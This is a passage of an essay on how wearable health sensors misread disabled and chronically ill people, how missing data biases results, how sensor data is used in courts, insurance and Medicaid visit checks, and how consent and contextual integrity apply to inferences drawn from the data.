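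With a rolling baseline, his bad days count as normal after a month of relapse, so his first good week looks like a sudden surge.

Separate baselines for good and bad periods would fit him better, but somebody has to say which period he is in. In *Self-Tracking to Do Less* (2023), Homewood proposes that pacing tools allow for a fluctuating body and support the user's own decisions. For *Cripping the Co-Design of Pacing Technologies For Energy-Limiting Conditions* (2025), Homewood, Hinkle and Kaklopoulou spent five weeks working remotely with people who have such conditions to design tools free of the usual assumptions about fatigue and productivity. For *Reconfiguring Our Data* (2025), Gómez Ortega and Vincenzi, who both have chronic conditions, spent six weeks examining what their own Garmin data captured and left out.

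### Movement, speech and hard landings

Software can mislabel a disabled person's movements or speech even when a camera or microphone records them accurately. For example, an autistic person may rock or flap their hands when happy or concentrating, and software may label the rocking as distress. They may also speak in a flat tone without being sad.

In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), Guo, Kamar and colleagues expected tools that infer emotion from a voice to fail for autistic people and people with some types of dementia. They also thought face analysis might misread people with autism, Parkinson's disease or a past stroke. They did not measure error rates to test these hypotheses.

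Comparing an autistic man's voice with his own usual voice would stop software from labelling him sad every day, but it wouldn't show what a change means. If he rocks twice as much as usual, he might be in pain or looking forward to a trip, and someone who knows him will often be better able than the software to tell which.

A fall detector could plausibly mistake a wheelchair transfer for a fall, because the person shifts their weight quickly and may land hard on the seat. These landings leave a clear trace in sensor data. In *Use of a Low-Cost, Chest-Mounted Accelerometer to Evaluate Transfer Skills*, software used that data to judge whether landings were smooth, with an accuracy of about 80%. A system can't just ignore transfers, because wheelchair users have a higher risk of falling during them, as *SAFER-Activities* (2026) points out.

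Nobody seems to have published how often fall detectors mistake transfers for falls. There is stronger evidence that they miss actual falls. Abou, Fliflet and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of Apple Watch fall detection feature among wheelchair users*, asked 25 non-disabled young adults to fall from a wheelchair deliberately, and the watch detected 14 of 300 falls. Staged falls may differ from real ones, but detecting under 5% of them is very poor. *Designing for the Intersection of Aging and Disability* explains that the detectors on the market were built for falls from a standing position. That design assumption could make a device both miss falls from a wheelchair and mistake transfers for falls.

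Missed falls matter a lot because many people can't get up alone. Rice, Peeler and colleagues (2025) report in *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* that people who use wheelchairs or scooters spend an average of nine minutes on the floor after a fall, and that 80% need help getting up. The team built its own detection algorithm and reported an accuracy above 99%. That is a large improvement, but someone who makes many transfers a day could still get regular false alarms.

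*SAFER-Activities* adds recordings of wheelchair use to its data on falls and everyday activities, because existing collections lacked wheelchair users. Developers can use these recordings to train and test camera systems on some of the movements missing from earlier systems' training data.

### How the bias gets in

Much of the bias begins with the absence of disabled people from the data. In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) used the GLOBEM data to check eight depression-detection algorithms for unequal error rates. They wanted to compare students by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status, disability and whether their parents had gone to college, but had to drop disability because the sample contained too few disabled students. They found bias in every algorithm for at least some of the other groups, so there is little reason to assume that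 disabled students fared well.

Recruiting more disabled people would make the test possible, but correction may still be difficult. When Zhang and colleagues gave one algorithm information on which students were the first in their family at college, its results became fairer for that group but seemed to become less fair by gender and sexual orientation. A single "disabled" category would also combine wheelchair users with people who have ME/CFS. In *Areas of Strategic Visibility*, a position statement on biometrics, Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues (2021) add that many people have several impairments that interact, and that the same impairment can change over time.

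Researchers can also recruit disabled people and then delete their data as outliers, or values far from the rest. Guo and colleagues warned that outlier-detection tools may flag disabled people's legitimate behaviour. One of their examples is software that uses the time someone takes on a task to separate people from bots, which can misclassify anyone who uses a screen reader or has difficulty moving quickly.

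The same mistake can happen with step data. A research team might discard every day below 1,000 steps, assuming the watch was lying on a table. For the woman who averages 3,000, that would remove about 33 days of real data a year and raise her apparent average by roughly 270 steps. The deleted days would be her worst, and the most important for a study of her illness. The team could instead check for a pulse to tell whether she was wearing the watch, which would keep the days she spent in bed in the data.

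Labels are another source of bias. Mankoff and colleagues give the example of untrained crowd workers labeling emotions in pictures of disabled people. If the workers mistake a stiff face for an angry one, a model trained on their labels learns the mistake. It can still score well in testing, because the test labels usually come from the same workers and contain the same error. Asking the people in the pictures how they felt would give better labels, at least for those who can answer.

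The last source of misreading is the goal that fitness apps set, which is generally more movement. This goal is sensible for most users. *The Quantified Body* (2025) cites studies in which step goals and reminders to stand increased activity, especially among sedentary people. Removing the reminders for everyone would lose some of this benefit.

Not all disabled people want to do less. In *Experiences of Wheelchair Users With Spinal Cord Injury With Self-Tracking*, nine people in Sweden described why activity and weight mattered so much to them. One man feared that gaining weight would force him into a wider wheelchair, which wouldn't fit through some hotel doors and would make it harder to get in and out of his car, bed and shower. A woman kept her Apple Watch in its ordinary mode because the wheelchair mode offered only four kinds of activity. She knew the calorie figures didn't suit her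 body, but she wanted a record of what she did and some praise at the end of the day. Another woman used no tracking device and had no use for heart-rate data, because hers barely varied. For her personal baseline, she chose to time herself moving around the house, and she tried to reach the bathroom within ten minutes.

Mankoff and colleagues suggest that time spent exerting oneself might be a fairer measure than speed or variety of exercise, since it suits more kinds of bodies. It could measure a wheelchair racer and a slow walker on the same scale. But someone with ME/CFS would need it as a daily limit, not a target, so an app has to let users choose whether the goal is a minimum or a maximum, as well as how much time to set.

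### What a population norm can reveal

Disabled people should not be compared only with themselves, because with a personal baseline, whatever the person had when tracking began counts as normal, including any untreated illness. Someone whose blood pressure has been 160/100 for years shows no change from their own baseline, but the pressure still damages their arteries.

This matters more for disabled people because doctors sometimes blame a new symptom on a known disability, an error called diagnostic overshadowing. Two of the nine people in the Swedish interviews had serious health problems besides their spinal injuries. One watched his diet because of type 2 diabetes, and the other tracked his blood pressure after a heart attack. Ordinary medical thresholds for blood pressure and blood sugar could reveal problems like theirs even if nothing had changed recently.

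Relying on a personal baseline can also hide undiagnosed illness. *Chronotropic Intolerance* cites an estimate that 90% of ME/CFS cases in the US go undiagnosed. Someone who has been ill for five years without knowing why will have a steady, low baseline, and an app that uses only that baseline will never suggest anything is wrong. Comparing their step count with those of other people their age might prompt them to see a doctor, though a low count wouldn't show that they had ME/CFS, since it could have many other causes.

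The two standards can also work together. In AHCJ's *How I Did It*, the journalist Rachel Fairbank describes how her Fitbit showed her resting heart rate rising during pregnancy and continuing to rise after the birth. Her own data showed the rise, but to see that it was unusual she needed to know that other women's heart rates usually return to normal. Doctors eventually diagnosed postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, in which the heart races when a person stands up. Homewood also credits her watch with showing that her near-fainting came from her heart, after measurements at the doctor's had found nothing. Tracking helped both women, but people who saw a doctor needlessly because of their tracker readings are less likely to appear in articles.

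A norm drawn from people with the same condition would stop an app from comparing a wheelchair user with a runner, but such groups are small and varied. One of the Swedish interviewees, an athlete, had heard that people with his type of injury can't raise their heart rate above 120, yet his armband had shown 136. Either the rule didn't fit him or the armband was wrong, and he couldn't tell which. A condition-specific norm can also hide an illness that is common in the group. If many people with a spinal cord injury have untreated high blood pressure, a high reading will look normal for them.

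## Is sensor data a neutral record of a person's health?

People can argue about which norm or baseline an app should use and still treat the step count underneath as plain fact. Heather Barnhart, a forensics research director, takes a similar view of devices in general. Writing in Forensic's *Smart Devices are Now Powerful Sources of Evidence*, she calls the most valuable witness in an investigation the one nobody sees. Applied to health, the argument has five steps:

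1. Sensors record automatically.
2. The data is therefore free of the errors of memory and self-report.
3. It therefore shows what the person did.
4. What a person does shows their health.
5. The data is therefore neutral evidence of their health.

A record can be inaccurate but still neutral. For example, a bathroom scale that is off by a random kilo is neutral because its errors affect everyone alike. A record is not neutral if its errors and gaps affect some people more than others, or if it depends on choices that favour one kind of life over another.

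### What designers decide in advance

A watch counts steps automatically, but people chose what it senses and what to call the result. Zhang and colleagues write that the builders of these systems often start from their own assumptions about users and from whatever is easy to sense. A watch can easily sense acceleration but not pain, so its record of someone's week includes a lot about movement and nothing about pain.

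Some decisions about what a device reports are hard to notice. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* (Mobley, Gittner and colleagues, 2026) describes giving Garmin watches to 300 women in slum communities in Kampala, Uganda. If someone slept more than once in a day, the watch reported only the longest sleep. A woman who slept four hours at night and three in the afternoon would be recorded as sleeping four hours. The rule gives researchers one comparable figure per night, but it makes shift workers and mothers of small babies appear to sleep less than they do.

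Software that recognises activities involves more choices. Hamidi and Osmani (2021), in *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments*, list the filter, the length of the slices the software cuts the signal into, the features it calculates and the position of the sensors. They cite an experiment in which three accelerometers on the body were enough to recognise every event except a slow fall, while a single one recognised only the most clear-cut fall. The number of sensors chosen can therefore affect whether a fall is recorded.

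Design choices don't make sensor data false, and clinical thermometers involve them too. A choice does little harm if the maker discloses it and has checked whom it affects, but few people check. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of sensing research from 2018 to 2022 in which only 5% of studies looked for algorithmic harm to people with sensitive attributes, and 90% of those studies considered only gender and age.

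### How wrong are people's own accounts?

The case for sensors is strongest when the alternative is relying on people's memory. In *Associations of physical activity and sedentary time with health-related quality of life*, people treated for kidney cancer reported an average of 12.7 hours of moderate or vigorous activity a week, but an activPAL monitor recorded 4.8. The correlation between the reported and recorded hours was only 0.19, so the people who reported the most activity were often not the most active according to the monitor. The two methods agreed on who met the activity guidelines barely more often than expected by chance.

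Other studies find smaller but still serious errors. In *The utility of physical activity questionnaires among African origin populations*, 38% of participants reported enough activity to meet the guidelines but fell short by accelerometer. In *Objectively and Subjectively Measured Physical Activity and Their Associations With Cardiometabolic Risk*, which covered 16,000 people in the UK, participants underestimated their sedentary time by an average of 2.86 hours a week, or about 25 minutes a day. By contrast, the 35 participants in *Validity and Reliability of a Self-administered Questionnaire for 24-hour Movement Behaviors* reported less moderate and vigorous activity than their devices recorded.

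Bad memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference between what people report and what monitors record. A questionnaire may count an hour of digging or carrying boxes as hard work, while a monitor that relies on steps and posture records very little. If someone reports a long walk with a rolling walker and her watch shows almost no steps, the watch has missed steps she took.

Sensors also compare well with the clinic. A doctor who sees a patient for five 15-minute visits a year has only 75 minutes with them, and the patient may be nervous or having an unusually good day. Roughly 15% to 30% of people with high blood pressure readings at a clinic have normal readings at home. A week of home measurements can correct the misleading clinic readings, which even a careful doctor can't do in a single visit.

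Sensors might help most when people can't judge their own state. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than a quarter of patients recognised that they had ever had a manic or hypomanic episode (a period of abnormally high mood and energy), while more than 80% recognised their past depressive episodes.

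The team gave 178 patients an Oura ring and followed them for up to two years. In the 43 who had at least one hypomanic period, models using only the ring's data distinguished those periods from stable ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the patients' daily ratings of mood, energy and anxiety. The ring-based models detected more of the hypomanic periods (92% against 85%) but produced slightly more false alarms.

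That is an impressive result for a device that requires no effort from the patient. But it can't show that the ring detects episodes that patients miss, because the "hypomanic" label came from the patients' own weekly questionnaires. If a patient didn't realise he was hypomanic and answered accordingly, the researchers would have labelled his week as stable and counted it as an error if the model flagged it.

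### Whose days are missing

A sensor record shows what someone did only while the device was on and working. The gaps are not random, which makes them more harmful.

Data from people who bought their own trackers underrepresents poorer, non-white and disabled people. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* compares 32,035 people who shared data from their own Fitbits with 22,474 who joined a study that supplied the device. Among the owners, 77.3% were white, compared with 55.1% of the other group. Only 1.8% of the owners were blind or had difficulty seeing, compared with 4.1% of the others, and 6.1% had household incomes of $10,000 to $25,000, compared with 15.2%.

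Researchers can also exclude people by design. The mental health data in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) came from a study that excluded people with major conditions that severely restricted their movement. A model can't learn from such data how to tell depression from a physical disability that keeps someone at home. The Framingham Heart Study included people with limited mobility, but Spartano and colleagues found that participants who returned enough data from both an Apple Watch and a second monitor were younger and healthier than the full group.

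Among people who wear a device, illness can affect which days of data researchers keep. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,901 Fitbit users. Researchers commonly discard any day with less than ten hours of wear. Together, this rule and limits on implausible step counts removed 74.4% of the days from people with major depression, compared with 20.9% from people without it.

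Most of the discarded days, about 142,000 out of 182,000, contained no steps, so the Fitbit was probably not being worn. The rest show a problem with the team's definition of wear, which counted an hour only if the Fitbit recorded a step in it. Someone who wore the device but spent most of the day in bed could fall below the ten-hour minimum, and the study would discard the kind of day that severe depression produces. *Use of Wearable Technology for Measuring and Characterizing Sedentary Behavior*, a review of dementia studies, found minimum wear times ranging from 8 to 24 hours a day.

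The rule also changes the results. Under the ten-hour rule, people with depression took 999 fewer steps a day than people without it. When Hurwitz and colleagues kept every day and adjusted for hours of wear, the difference was 796 steps. Neither figure is clearly better, because adjusting for hours that contain steps also removes some of the inactivity the researchers wanted to measure.

The direction of the bias is more convincing than its size, so the 74.4% figure needs some caution. The share of days on which people wore their Fitbits was about 6 percentage points lower for those who reported depressive symptoms in a survey than for those who didn't, but for people diagnosed with major depression the gap was about 60 points. More severe illness could explain part of that difference. However, when the team compared people before and after the diagnosis of a mental disorder, the share of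 days worn didn't fall significantly more than in people without a diagnosis.

Cho, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health*, studied 218 US adults aged 18 to 30 who wore smartwatches for up to about a year. Activity data was missing on 18% of days, and 41% of the participants had at least one gap of a week or more. Using a model, the team estimated that people were more likely to have missing data on their less active days, and that people with jobs had more gaps. Nobody can check the first result directly, because there is no record of how active people were on the missing days.

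There are many ordinary reasons for gaps:

- People with advanced Parkinson's disease may be unable to fasten the strap when their medication wears off, according to *Next‐Generation Brain Health Monitoring Enabled by Integrated Wearable AI Infrastructure*, so the worst hours are the likeliest to be missing.
- Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to recharge their devices when their symptoms were mild, as *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* reports.
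- *Mitigating data quality challenges in ambulatory wrist-worn wearable monitoring* mentions morning showers, which remove the same part of every day.
- In Kampala, where about 30% of nights were missing, one of the commonest patterns was a missing fifth night. The watch's battery lasts five days.

Suppose a man walks 6,000 steps on good days and 1,000 on bad ones, and has equal numbers of each. His true average is 3,500. If he wears his watch on 90% of the good days but only 30% of the bad ones, his recorded average is 4,750. If he never wears it on bad days, his recorded average stays at 6,000 even if his bad days become more frequent.

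Researchers can't correct for gaps in the data by assuming that sick people always wear their devices less. Halabi and colleagues found fewer gaps in activity data during hypomanic periods (11.4%) than during stable ones (15.1%). Hurwitz and colleagues found that people with several kinds of chronic illness, including blood disorders, wore their Fitbits more than healthy people did.

Good support can prevent many gaps in the data. Two groups of people with Parkinson's disease wore wrist devices for a median of more than 21 hours a day over two to three years. The devices were comfortable, and staff noticed problems and helped. Some researchers also propose using gaps as a sign of illness. This could work for a patient whose habits are well known, but a model that counts an uncharged watch as a symptom will sometimes be wrong because the patient has only lost the charger.

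### Do people behave differently when a device is watching?

People probably walk more when they know someone is counting their steps. An earlier meta-analysis found a small effect of this kind, about 0.27 of a standard deviation. If daily steps vary as much as they did in the tracker-owner study below, that would be roughly 900 steps a day.

Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, doubt that result. They note that 13 of the meta-analysis's 18 estimates were compatible with no effect, and that two pedometer studies accounted for much of the average effect. They then ran two experiments. Participants wore a red device for one week, believing it measured activity, and a black device for another, believing it measured sleep. Both devices measured both things. In both experiments, people walked no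 more and slept no differently when they thought the researchers were measuring that behaviour.

In *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity*, König, Pasko and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people, all of whom already owned a tracker or used a phone app, to report their steps for the two weeks before and the two weeks after joining the study. Their average step count didn't change once researchers were watching.

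This objection to neutrality is therefore weaker than it first appears, at least for research. The studies don't rule out a lasting change that begins when someone first buys a tracker, because most people in König's study had used theirs for more than a year. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, from October 2026, found little change during monitoring but notes that it could not detect a steady shift from the first day. Most participants in this research have also been children or healthy younger adults, according to *Physical Activity Measurement Reactivity Among Midlife Adults*.

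More importantly, none of these people stood to lose anything. Someone whose insurance discount or benefit payment depends on the data has much more reason to fake a walk than a student in a two-week experiment, but there is almost no research on people with money at stake.

### Two people with the same trace

Suppose every problem so far has been solved, and Ruth and Ian wear perfect sensors that never run out of power. For two weeks their data is identical. Each day, they both take 1,500 steps, spend eleven hours in bed, make few calls and stay at home.

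Ruth has long Covid. She has just finished a large project and cleared two weeks to rest, as she does after every project. She is enjoying a pile of novels. Ian is depressed. He has stopped answering his friends and can't face getting dressed.

Because their data is identical, software that receives nothing else has to give the same answer for Ruth and Ian. It would be wrong about Ruth if it reported depression and wrong about Ian if it reported a healthy rest, which could be dangerous. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the data already records their behaviour perfectly but doesn't include the reasons for it.

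Real traces are never identical, and the differences between them let models do better than guessing. Ian might wake at four every morning, or pick up his phone 200 times a day, and a model could learn that these habits are more common in depression. But this only gives a probability. If seven in ten people with a certain trace are depressed, a score of 70% describes the group fairly, and the other three may be people like Ruth.

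Comparing each of them with their own past doesn't separate them either, because both have become much less active. It is still useful. It shows that something changed and roughly when, which is a good reason for a friend or doctor to get in touch. Ruth could then explain her plan in one sentence. Ian might say he is fine, so her word and his silence can't be the only evidence, just as the ring data shouldn't be for someone with bipolar disorder. (An AI-written explanation that picks one of the two stories without asking would be over-reading.)

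The argument therefore fails as it stands, mostly where it infers behaviour from the recording and health from behaviour. A weaker version is still defensible. Sensor data is often better than memory for how much someone moved and when, and a change in the data can be a reason to ask questions. The data is much weaker evidence of why they moved, how it felt or whether they could do it again tomorrow.

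### In court

Courts often need to know only when somebody moved, which is what wearables record best. In a Connecticut case, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife. Her Fitbit recorded her moving for about an hour after the time he gave for the shooting, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022. The prosecution didn't need to know how many steps she took or how healthy she was.

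The data can also be used against the person who wore the device. In Pennsylvania in 2015, a woman told police that a man had woken her and raped her. Police charged her with making a false report, based partly on Fitbit data that showed her awake and walking when she said she had been asleep. But inferring from a device's sleep record that someone lied is a large step, and people can also get times wrong after a frightening event that really happened.

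Watch data can help to put the events of a day in order, but it doesn't record intention, as a recent trial shows. CBS News' *What happens to Lindsay Clancy after verdict in murder trial?* (2026) reports that Clancy pleaded not guilty to murdering her three children in January 2023. In August 2026, a digital forensics specialist presented Apple Watch data from the day of the killings, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Lindsay Clancy's Apple Watch data reveal?* (2026). The jury couldn't agree. *Holdout juror in Lindsay Clancy trial explains decision that led to mistrial* (Boggs and O'Bier, 2026) reports that the lone holdout said the evidence had convinced him that she planned the killings. The judge later refused a defence request to find her not guilty (CBS News, *Judge denies Lindsay Clancy's long-shot bid for a not-guilty finding*, 2026).

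Wearers have also used their data to support their own claims. In 2014, a Canadian law firm said it would use a client's Fitbit data to show that an accident had left her less active than other women of her age and profession. The same data could have made her look uninjured if compared with data from a different group.

It is hard to know how often investigators obtain this kind of data. Klosowski (2026), in *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*, found that most makers of these devices don't publish transparency reports, which technology companies usually use to disclose government requests for users' data.

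### Insurance and disability benefits

The clearest insurance example is a machine that treats sleep apnoea. People with the condition often sleep in a mask connected to a pump that keeps their airway open, and the pump records how long they use it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, generally keeps paying only if the patient uses the machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period during the first three months. Many private insurers apply similar rules.

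An insurer can reasonably refuse to pay for a machine that a patient doesn't use, but the rule treats every gap in use the same way. A patient with a blocked nose, a badly fitting mask or a week in hospital can miss the target and still need the treatment. An accurate record of hours can still be poor evidence that the patient doesn't need or want the machine.

Life insurers mostly use wearables for rewards. Since 2018, the US company John Hancock has included in its life policies a programme that rewards healthy behaviour, which customers can record with a tracker. If a reward depends on steps counted at the wrist, a person with a rolling walker will earn almost nothing for a long walk, while someone else could earn steps by attaching the tracker to a dog. An insurer could also refuse a health claim because of a watch's step count, but there seems to be no well-documented case of this.

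There also seems to be no public case of a benefits agency stopping disability payments because of data from a watch. The concern is still reasonable, because private disability insurers already film some claimants to try to catch them doing something they said they couldn't do, and step data could serve the same purpose more cheaply.

Sensor data would often leave out what a disability benefit assessor needs to know. Assessors for the UK's Personal Independence Payment, for example, have to consider whether someone can do an activity safely, repeatedly, to an acceptable standard and in a reasonable time. A record of 6,000 steps on Tuesday shows that a claimant walked, but not that she was in pain or that she spent Wednesday and Thursday in bed because of it. If she left the watch on its charger on those two days, the record would include only the day that counts against her claim.

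Measurement errors could add to the problem, for example if a watch overcounts the wheelchair pushes of the most severely impaired claimants.

### Electronic visit verification

The largest documented use of location data to check on disabled people's care is in Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires states to verify home visits electronically if Medicaid pays for home health services or personal care, such as help with washing, dressing and eating. The system must record the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times.

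Electronic records are meant to stop agencies from billing for visits that never happened, a fraud that does occur and leaves people without help they need. They are also less likely to contain honest mistakes about times than a paper timesheet filled in at the end of the week.

Many states use a phone app that records a care worker's GPS location at the start and end of a visit. The worker is usually with the disabled client, so the app usually records the client's location too. It directly measures only the phone's position, so it can't show whether the worker helped the client bathe or sat in the kitchen. A weak signal can also make a real visit look false.

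In 2021, the research institute Data & Society published interviews by Alexandra Mateescu with care workers and disabled people who used these systems. They described pay that arrived late or not at all after technical errors, and pressure to stay at home because a check-in from elsewhere could raise a flag. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that people change their behaviour when money and care depend on the data, even if students with an accelerometer do not. If a man stops going to the library with his care worker to avoid trouble with the app, his location record will make him look more housebound than he is.

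The federal law doesn't require satellite tracking. A call from the client's landline at the start and end of a visit can supply the same six facts when the care takes place at home. This works less well when the visit includes a trip to the shops, which is one reason states and agencies prefer the app.

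## Consent to being measured and consent to being inferred about

People who depend on Medicaid home care can hardly refuse a check-in app. Someone who buys a watch has much more choice, and the makers of wearables and health assistants rely on that choice to justify what they record. But users mostly agree to measurement, such as counting steps, and software may then infer things they never meant to share.

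### Four conditions for valid consent

Consent is valid if it is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. This means the person understands what will happen to the data, can refuse without a serious penalty, agrees to a particular use, and can change their mind later.

Most people don't read privacy policies closely enough to give informed consent. In a chapter of *Questions of Data Governance for Data from Digital Home Health Products* (Cohen, Kramer and colleagues, 2024), the legal scholar Barbara Evans cites a survey in which 97% of Americans recalled being asked to accept a company's privacy policy, but only 9% said they always read such policies. She suspects that even 9% is too high. Even a careful reader who bought a watch in 2019 couldn't have known what a model trained in 2025 would be able to infer from its data.

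A personal watch best meets the condition that consent be voluntary, since the owner can choose not to wear it. The choice is less free if an insurer offers a discount for wearing it, a clinic makes it part of treatment, or a parent buys it for a teenager.

The specific condition is the hardest to meet. A single "I agree" often covers at least four permissions, and withdrawing each of them has a different effect:

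| Permission | Example with a step counter | What happens if the user withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The app records her steps | Recording stops, and the developer can delete the stored steps |
| Inferring | Software estimates whether she is depressed | The developer can delete the estimate, but anyone who saw it still knows |
| Passing on | An insurer, advertiser or chatbot receives her steps or the estimate | Transfers stop, but each recipient has its own copy |
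| Training | The developer uses her data to build a model | The next model can leave her out, but the old one keeps what it learned |

People can reasonably want some uses of their data and not others. A man with a family history of stroke may want his watch to check for an irregular pulse but not want his life insurer to learn the result. Someone else may gladly give data to train a model but prefer not to know what it would predict about her.

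Giving permission to pass data on also changes whose rules apply to it. NiaHealth, a health company whose customers can connect their data to ChatGPT or Claude, warns them that its privacy policy no longer covers the data once a chatbot has received it. The chatbot company's terms then govern how long it keeps the data and whether it uses the data for training, so customers have two policies to read even if they gave permission with one click.

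### From step counting to pregnancy

Suppose Maya lets a fitness app count her steps. A year later, the developer adds a model that estimates which users are pregnant, and it marks Maya as likely to be, though she has told nobody.

Inferring health conditions from wearable data is technically plausible, at least when the data include more than step counts. Apple's behavioural model was good at identifying pregnancy when combined with pulse data, though its test didn't show that a watch could detect pregnancy early. StepFM, which uses step counts alone, did much worse at identifying depression.

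The developer could argue that it has taken nothing new from Maya, because she shared her step data and anyone may draw conclusions from information they already have. A friend who notices her turning down wine might make the same guess, and nobody would expect the friend to ask permission first.

But the inference gives the developer a fact that it could otherwise have learned only by asking her, and she could have refused to answer. The developer also stores its guess in a database that it can search, sell or lose, while loyalty discourages a friend who guesses from telling others. So consent to step counting shouldn't count as consent to a pregnancy estimate, even if the terms of service mentioned "insights".

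Consent matters more because the estimate may well be wrong. If 3% of 10,000 women using the app are pregnant, and the model detects 80% of them but also flags 15% of the others, it will flag 240 pregnant women and 1,455 who aren't. Most of the women then shown advertisements for prams would not be pregnant, and the mistake could be very painful for someone who has just had a miscarriage.

Correctly inferring that someone is depressed might get them help. A user who switches on a feature described as "look for signs of low mood and tell only me" has agreed to that inference, even if she doesn't know which measurements the model uses. The same feature would be much harder to defend if it ran without her knowledge or told her employer.

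The timing of the request matters too. If an app asks for permission to check for pregnancy only after its model has detected signs of one, the request itself reveals the result. The app has to ask every user before it runs the model.

### Contextual integrity and individual control

On the view that privacy is control over information about oneself, the developer wronged Maya because it learned something without her permission. Evans describes this view as the leading account of privacy since the 1970s, and it explains why companies put so much effort into notices and consent buttons.

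The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account of privacy, contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. She argues that information always moves within some social setting, such as medicine, friendship or work, and that each setting has norms about who may tell what to whom. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows those norms. Describing a flow means specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves.

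For example, a physiotherapist receives a patient's step count in confidence, to plan her exercises. Sending the same number to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine, because the recipient and the terms would have changed, even though the information and the patient had not. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested its assistant could help people compare insurance plans using their own patterns of health care. That would use the information for the user's benefit, whereas an insurer using the same patterns to set her price would be a very different flow of information.

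Evans gives an example that fits this account, although she explains it with the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that privacy depends on the relationships that produce the information. Since 1961, doctors have sent heart patients home with Holter monitors, which record an ECG during daily life, and the monitors caused no notable privacy incidents in six decades. A Holter monitor collects intimate data in the home, as a watch does, but everyone who handles the recording has a duty of confidentiality to the patient. A watch maker or app developer may have no such duty.

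Contextual integrity and a simple control view of privacy lead to different conclusions when a person has clicked "agree" to something that breaks the norms for sharing her information, such as an app selling her pulse data to a data broker. Her agreement makes the sale acceptable on the control view, but it can still be wrong under contextual integrity. The two accounts also differ when a doctor sends an unconscious patient's records to an intensive-care unit, which is plainly appropriate even though the patient has no control over it.

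Evans goes further, arguing that consent doesn't protect privacy even when people understand it. Someone who chooses to broadcast their own surgery exercises control while giving up privacy. She compares consent forms to the fake thermostats in some office buildings, which keep workers happy but aren't connected to the heating. Other people's choices also affect a person's privacy. If enough women who resemble Maya share data about their pregnancies with researchers, a model can make a good guess about her from a little data, even though she took no part in the research.

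Contextual integrity is hard to apply to a chatbot that reads a decade of watch data, because the practice is too new to have settled norms and it is unclear whether it should follow those of a doctor's office, a search engine or a shop. Existing norms can also be bad. Relatives and care staff may be used to discussing a disabled woman's health without her, and a rule that simply protected custom would protect this practice. Nissenbaum answers that custom is only presumed to be right, and that people should judge a new flow of information by whether it serves the purposes of the setting, such as healing in medicine. This is sensible, but people disagree about those purposes, especially when a company is selling the service.

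Inference is also an awkward fit for contextual integrity, because the developer works out Maya's pregnancy from data it already holds, and no one passes that information to it. The best reply is that the developer now has a new kind of information, and the norms for sharing a pregnancy differ from those for sharing a step count. Contextual integrity then reaches the same verdict as the control view, but its reason would still hold if the list of terms were longer.

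Norms describe what is usual in a group, but individuals vary a lot, so consent is still needed. Contextual integrity is better than consent for deciding what a company should never ask for, but it is worse for letting people choose among the remaining uses.

### What patients, clinicians and developers think

Two 2026 studies interviewed people about passive sensing in health care, mainly mental health care. Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, spoke to 102 people for about 45 minutes each. "Computer perception" is their term for systems that both sense a person's behaviour and interpret it. These are the numbers who raised concerns about privacy and about harm to patients:

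| Group | Privacy and data protection | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Their caregivers (20) | 20 | 18 |
| Clinicians (20) | 17 | 16 |
| Developers (21) | 16 | 9 |
| Ethics, law and policy scholars (21) | 19 | 18 |

The interviewers asked everyone about privacy, so the high numbers in that column don't show that it was people's main concern. Clinicians and developers differed over harm. Clinicians worried that false alarms would lead to unnecessary treatment, and that patients would rely on their phones' data instead of speaking for themselves.

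Many of the researchers, clinicians and scholars interviewed thought that a single consent form at the start of care was out of date. Interviewees also pointed out that patients may feel they have to share data to keep their access to care. Several urged dynamic consent, in which patients receive continuing explanations and can allow or refuse particular uses of their data over time. The researchers who conducted the interviews propose agreeing a written plan with each patient in advance that sets out what the system will monitor, when someone will act on it, and what happens if the patient disagrees with the software. They haven't tested dynamic consent or the written plan.

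*Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, by Deeney, Sonig and colleagues, reports in more detail on 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 caregivers. These seem to be the same 40 people as in the larger study, since the recruitment, dates and demographics match, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

Of the 40 participants, 29 considered the data highly sensitive, and more than half wanted to be able to pause the monitoring, for example during funerals, family arguments, showers or sex. One caregiver said that intimacy or a difficult bowel movement could raise someone's heart rate, and that neither was the doctor's business. Others were relaxed, and one teenager compared the monitoring to wearing a Fitbit. Eighteen of the 20 caregivers were reluctant to let the data go beyond the clinical team, compared with 9 of the 20 adolescents.

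Despite this, 28 of the 40 participants had moderate to high trust in existing protections, and nobody expressed low trust. Some assumed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered the data. Deeney and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding. It would be one for a consumer app, but HIPAA may well apply when a hospital collects the data to treat a patient, so the participants' mistake was to expect the same protection everywhere.

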